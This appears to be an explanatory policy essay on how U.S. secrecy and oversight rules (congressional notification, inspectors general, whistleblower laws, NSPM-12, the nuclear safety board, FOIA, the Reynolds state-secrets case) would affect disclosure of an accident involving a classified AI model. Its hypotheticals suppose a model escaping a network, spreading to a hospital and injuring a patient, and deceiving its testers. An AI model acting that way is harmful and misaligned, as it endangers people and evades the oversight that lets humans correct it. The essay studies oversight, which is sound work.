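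The president can tell fewer legislators about a covert action, an operation to influence events abroad in which the government means to hide its role. The president must approve each one in writing and normally report the approval to both intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight people: the chair and senior minority member of each committee, and the two parties' leaders in each house. Training a model would not be a covert action, but secretly using one to sabotage a foreign network could be. If the model then spread to a hospital in a third country, the agencies would have to report this as a "significant failure", perhaps only to the eight members who knew of the operation.

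The defense secretary reports on special access programs every year to the armed services committees and the defense appropriations subcommittees. For the most restricted, known as waived programs, the secretary can limit the information to the chair and senior minority member of each of those four panels. The nuclear weapons side of the Energy Department has a similar rule. These annual reports mostly cover costs and milestones, so an accident might not appear in them. Intelligence agencies call their equivalents controlled access programs, and since 2022 they have had to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees before creating one.

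Legislators who learn of an accident can hold closed hearings, cut a program's budget or press officials to declassify the facts. The Constitution also protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers into a subcommittee's record. Few members have done the same, partly because their colleagues could discipline them and agencies might tell them less in future. Legislators can also negotiate with an agency over what to release, but this is slower. In December 2014 the Senate intelligence committee published a long summary of its investigation into the CIA's detention and interrogation program, which had begun in 2002, after arguing with the agency for months over what to black out. The full report is still classified.

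### Inspectors general and cleared whistleblowers

The Defense and Energy departments and the main intelligence agencies each have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can investigate an accident and report to the agency's head and Congress. Inspectors general have staff with clearances, so classification alone does not keep them out. But the defense secretary can stop an investigation that touches on intelligence or operational plans if necessary to protect national security, and must explain the decision to Congress. The president can also remove inspectors general. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including those at Defense and Energy. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

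Inspectors general are also the main lawful route for an insider who wants to tell Congress about a secret accident. Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the agency's head, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the insider can go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency's head and follow instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

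An urgent concern includes a serious problem or violation of law in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. An engineer's report that managers had hidden a model's escape would probably qualify, but a complaint that the project was scaling up too quickly might not.

The procedure failed at the seven-day step in 2019. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The inspector general told the committees that a complaint existed, which started a public dispute, and only after that did they receive it. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent.

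Whistleblowers in intelligence agencies also have weaker protection against retaliation than most federal employees, because they must generally rely on reviews inside the government instead of going to court. An engineer on a classified project cannot work without a security clearance, and judges rarely second-guess a decision to revoke one. Elsewhere in the government, staff whose job is to find problems can also have weaker protection. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group, complained in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a federal employment board had canceled normal whistleblower rights for employees whose job descriptions let them act on problems they discover. A government engineer who tested models for dangerous behavior could be among them. Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed a bill to restore these employees' rights.

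### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley is also the lead sponsor of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would protect people who report dangers at AI developers. According to Legisletter's tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, senators introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, and sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. The tracker lists no later action, and the bill will lapse with the current Congress. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups backed the bill in a letter to the committee's chair. Grassley is concerned that AI companies' nondisclosure and severance agreements discourage employees from going to the government.

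The bill would protect employees who report lawbreaking or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Such a danger might include an escape that injured nobody and that no law required the company to report. Employees could go to a regulator, the attorney general or any member of Congress. An employee fired in retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

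The bill would probably not cover government staff. It defines an employer as any "person", including a contractor or subcontractor, who is engaged in commerce and pays someone for work. It does not name government agencies, so the usual presumption that "person" excludes the government would apply. An engineer at an AI company in a national consortium or at Lawrence Livermore's private operator would therefore have the new rights, but a Navy scientist doing the same work would not.

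The bill also does not mention classified information. It protects only a "lawful act", so an engineer who sent classified logs to a congressional office with no secure way to receive them could lose the bill's protection and face prosecution. A cautious engineer might report the unclassified fact that something had gone wrong and ask the office to arrange a secure meeting.

### Cyber-incident reports

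Security officials might hear of an escaped model before Congress does. On June 12, 2026, a week after the president's memorandum on AI in national security systems, the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), or NSPM-12, ordered new incident-reporting standards for those systems. The NSA's director had 60 days to recommend the standards, including thresholds for when an agency must report. The Committee on National Security Systems, whose chair comes from the National Security Council staff, then had 60 days to adopt them. Agencies then get 60 days to change their own procedures, so the new rules would take effect around December 9, 2026, if everyone used all the time allowed.

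NSPM-12 requires agencies to report any incident that meets the thresholds to the NSA's director or to one of three chief information officers, who cover the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and civilian agencies. It applies to incidents that "occur on or impact" a national security system. A model that broke out of a classified test network would very likely count even if it hurt no one, so in this respect the duty is broader than California's. A model that deceived its testers without breaching any computer's security might not count at all.

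The NSA's director can also issue an emergency directive ordering an agency to take any lawful action on a threatened system, including one that a contractor runs. If a model was spreading through military networks, the director could have it shut off. But all the required reports stay inside the executive branch. NSPM-12 does not require anyone to tell Congress or the public about an incident, and under its final section, no measure may impede military or intelligence activities. If the escaped model belonged to the NSA, the agency could satisfy the memorandum by reporting to its own director.

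### A safety board for secret nuclear sites

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which Congress created in 1988, inspects secret sites and publishes what it can. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), the government had until then shielded nuclear weapons production from independent oversight, and workers, neighbors and the environment had suffered serious harm.

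The GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's investigative arm, describes a board with a staff of about 110 that oversees roughly 100 facilities at 10 Energy Department sites. Inspectors work full time at five of the sites and write weekly reports, while engineers write monthly reports on the other five. The board normally posts these reports on its website. It can investigate accidents and dangerous practices and send the energy secretary formal recommendations. It must publish these recommendations, and the secretary must answer them in writing. The board cannot make rules, fine anyone or shut a facility down.

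The board's investigation at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons, shows how much such a body can disclose. Workers had alleged problems with quality checks on components that help keep nuclear explosives safe. The board identified 19 possible improvements and released a public version of its report in October 2025. If the board can publish a safety review of bomb assembly, a similar body could probably publish one on an AI laboratory's containment procedures.

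The board is now struggling to do this work. It should have five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and it needs three for a quorum. It has lacked a quorum since January 2025, and Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that Patricia Lee became the only remaining member that October. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board could no longer issue formal recommendations, only nonbinding advice. Such advice is easier for the secretary to ignore, because rejecting a formal recommendation required a public statement.

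The Energy Department has also started refusing the board information. In July 2025, DNFSB (2025) had no refusals to report to Congress for the previous six months. A year later, DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit refusals in six months and called the board's access problems the worst in its history. Officials had stopped sending weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant, kept board staff out of meetings on nuclear experiments in Nevada and blacked out parts of safety reports from the Nevada site. The board could not finish a review of electrical testers at Pantex that help keep stray current out of nuclear explosives.

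The dispute is over who decides what information the board needs. The law entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. In an April letter to the energy secretary, DNFSB (2026) says the secretary may refuse access only to people who lack a clearance or don't need the information for their duties. The department asserted in a March 2026 memorandum that the secretary can also decide that a subject is outside the board's jurisdiction. The board has the better reading of the words "as the Board considers necessary", but it has no power to enforce them and can only complain to the secretary and Congress.

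Then, in the summer of 2026, the board stopped posting its weekly and monthly reports while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive information, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. By October, some findings were reaching the press again. ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) cited a September staff report that an underground waste site in New Mexico had narrowly avoided two accidents. In late November, the board still lacked full access in Nevada, according to Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026).

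The board's authority covers nuclear facilities, so its inspectors might learn of an AI failure that affected a plutonium plant but would have no reason to visit a data center. Congress could create a similar board for AI. The nuclear board's recent history suggests that an AI board should have a way to enforce its right of access, such as a lawsuit or an automatic cut in funds, and should be able to keep working when a president leaves its seats empty. It would have less experience than the nuclear board in judging what it could safely publish, so officials might at first insist on reviewing everything before publication.

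### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Private AI developers have recently let in outside inspectors. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They work within agreed scopes and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

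These evaluators need the companies' consent, while the nuclear board has a legal right of access. In practice, though, the evaluators may currently see more. A company also has some reason to keep letting them in, because shutting them out after announcing their access would attract attention.

If one of these companies joined a classified project, it could not keep its promise to let evaluators publish their findings about that project. Evaluators would have to hold clearances and have a need to know, and officials could classify any findings they produced for the government. They would have to sign agreements to submit their writing for review. The government could then block a whole report, whereas Anthropic can now require only narrow redactions. Some evaluators might refuse clearances to avoid restrictions on what they write about other companies.

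Evaluators could still publish what they found in unclassified tests of the company's commercial models. But the company might move its most capable models into the classified program, and evaluators would then have access only to older ones. They could tell the public that their access had shrunk, unless the reason was secret.

### Freedom-of-information requests

The First Amendment does not entitle the public to see government records, so outsiders depend on the Freedom of Information Act. The Act covers agencies' records but not those of Congress, and it usually does not cover records that only a private contractor holds. An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the secret parts.

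*Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* explains the two exemptions that matter most. Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under the president's executive order. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, including Restricted Data, patent applications under secrecy orders, and intelligence sources and methods. Judges have tended to look less closely at refusals under Exemption 3 because they have little left to decide once they accept that a statute covers a record.

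In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not question whether a document was properly classified. Congress changed the law the next year, and judges now decide this for themselves and may read the documents in private. In practice they defer heavily to officials. They will usually rule for an agency without a trial if its sworn statements are reasonably specific and nothing suggests bad faith. When Quist wrote, around 2002, a federal appeals court had only once upheld, on the merits, a lower court's decision to reject an agency's claim that documents were classified. That was in 1995, in a case against the FBI.

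People who request secret records are more likely to get them when officials have already discussed the contents publicly. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York ordered the government to release much of a legal memorandum on killing an American citizen with a drone, because officials had publicly explained the same reasoning. If a president described an AI accident in a speech, journalists could use the speech to argue for the release of documents on the same points. This may give officials a reason to say nothing about an accident.

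An agency can also refuse to say whether it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. In 1976 an appeals court accepted that such an answer might be lawful, but required the agency to justify it in public as fully as it could. The executive order now permits this response whenever the existence of records is itself classified.

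Suppose a reporter asks the NSA for records about a model that escaped from its network in March. If the agency refused to say whether it had records only when there had been an escape, its refusal would reveal the escape. It therefore has to refuse whether or not there was one, and the reporter learns nothing. Courts have occasionally rejected such responses. In 2013 an appeals court ruled that the CIA could no longer refuse to say whether it had records about drone strikes, because the president and other officials had made the agency's interest in them obvious.

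### *United States v. Reynolds*

Someone injured by an escaped model could try to find out what happened by suing. Civilians can generally sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, and both sides can demand evidence. But the government can use the state-secrets privilege to keep that evidence out of the case. The Supreme Court set out the modern rules for the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a case about an accident report.

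On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber took off from Georgia to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire, and the plane crashed near Waycross, killing nine of the 13 people on board. Three of the dead were civilian engineers, Albert Palya, Robert Reynolds and William Brauner. Their widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew members' statements.

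The Air Force refused to release the documents. Its secretary, Thomas Finletter, formally claimed privilege, saying the plane had been on "a highly secret mission" and carried confidential equipment. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the documents would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The government offered instead to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members.

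The trial judge, William Kirkpatrick, asked to read the documents alone before deciding. When the government refused that too, he treated its negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000 in total. An appeals court agreed, reasoning that if the government could keep evidence even from a judge, it would be deciding its own case.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision, six to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that the head of the department must claim the privilege personally, after considering the matter, and that a judge must decide whether the claim is justified. The judge should look harder at the claim when the other side badly needs the evidence. But if the circumstances show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets, the judge should not insist on seeing the documents, even in private. Once a court is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, the privilege holds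 however much the other side needs the evidence. Vinson thought the widows' need was weak because they had not taken up the offer to question the crew. The widows settled for $170,000 later that year.

No justice had read the report. The Air Force declassified it in the 1990s, and in 2000 Palya's daughter, Judith Palya Loether, found it through a website that sold old accident reports. It contained the evidence of negligence that the widows had wanted. The Air Force had failed to install heat shields that its own technical orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires, and the report concluded that the plane had not been safe to fly. Investigators also found that the civilians had not been properly briefed on emergency procedures. The report did not explain how the secret equipment worked.

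The families believe that the government deceived the courts to hide its negligence. In their view, officials cited equipment that really was secret to withhold a report that did not reveal the secret. They think the doctrine the Supreme Court then created invites further abuse, because officials know that a judge may never check their claims. After the justices declined to reopen the case in 2003, the families sued for fraud on the court.

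The families lost in *Herring v. United States* (2005). Finletter had warned against disclosing the plane's mission "or information concerning its operation or performance", and the Third Circuit thought he could reasonably have meant the B-29 itself, not just the equipment. The United States was fighting in Korea with B-29s when he made the claim in 1950, and details that looked harmless decades later might have helped an enemy then. The families also had to prove deliberate fraud, which is a very demanding standard.

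The Third Circuit's reading is possible, but it doesn't justify withholding the whole report from Kirkpatrick. The Soviet Union was already flying its own copy of the B-29, so keeping the plane's ordinary workings secret had limited value. A judge who read the report in private could have given the widows the finding about the heat shields and withheld the rest. Officials may have sincerely believed that any crash report could help an enemy, and may also have been glad not to disclose this one. The privilege does not require a court to find out which motive mattered.

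A lawsuit over an AI accident could go the same way. Suppose a military model escaped, disrupted a hospital's equipment and injured a patient. The patient would need the model's logs to prove that engineers had been careless, but the logs might also show how the model attacks computer networks. If the head of the department claimed privilege over the logs, the patient would have to prove negligence without them. Questioning the engineers might not help, since much of what they knew would also be classified. Judges have dismissed some modern lawsuits entirely because secrets were central to them.

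Judges now sometimes read disputed evidence in private, though *Reynolds* does not require them to. Since 2009 the Justice Department has also had a policy against defending privilege claims meant to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. The attorney general must approve each claim, but litigants cannot enforce the policy. Such a policy could have helped the widows if someone at the department had compared the report with Finletter's claim.

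Secrecy can also obstruct criminal trials, because defendants are entitled to see the evidence. Prosecutors dropped some charges against Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, because documents they needed were classified. An official who illegally covered up an AI accident might escape trial for the same reason.

### The rule against hiding mistakes

The Justice Department's policy echoes Executive Order 13526, which forbids officials to classify information "in order to" hide the same things. The ban therefore applies only when hiding them is the official's purpose. If an AI accident report both embarrasses a laboratory and describes a weakness that an enemy could exploit, officials can lawfully classify the weakness. They should not classify a paragraph showing that managers ignored a warning unless it also reveals something harmful.

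The order encourages people with authorized access to challenge a classification they believe in good faith is wrong. The agency should answer within 60 days. Challengers who lose can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the departments and agencies that classify the most, along with the National Archives and the White House. The order forbids retaliation, but an engineer might reasonably doubt that managers would welcome a challenge. Agencies reported several hundred formal challenges a year in the mid-2010s, compared with tens of millions of classification decisions.

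The director of the Information Security Oversight Office can also require an agency to declassify information it classified in violation of the executive order, although the agency can appeal to the president. If the director is the only person in the office with access to a special access program, he or she would have to notice the violation without the staff's help.

Outsiders can raise the rule in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, because Exemption 1 covers only information that is "properly classified". To win, they would normally need evidence that officials wanted to hide a mistake, and officials seldom write that down. Any such evidence would most likely be in the records the agency is withholding.

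An easier option is to ask the agency to review a particular document for declassification, which does not require proof of anyone's motive. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal to the same interagency panel. The panel has often released at least part of what agencies withheld, and requesters have done far better there than in court. But an appeal can take years, and requesters must describe the document well enough for officials to find it, which is hard if they don't know an accident has happened.
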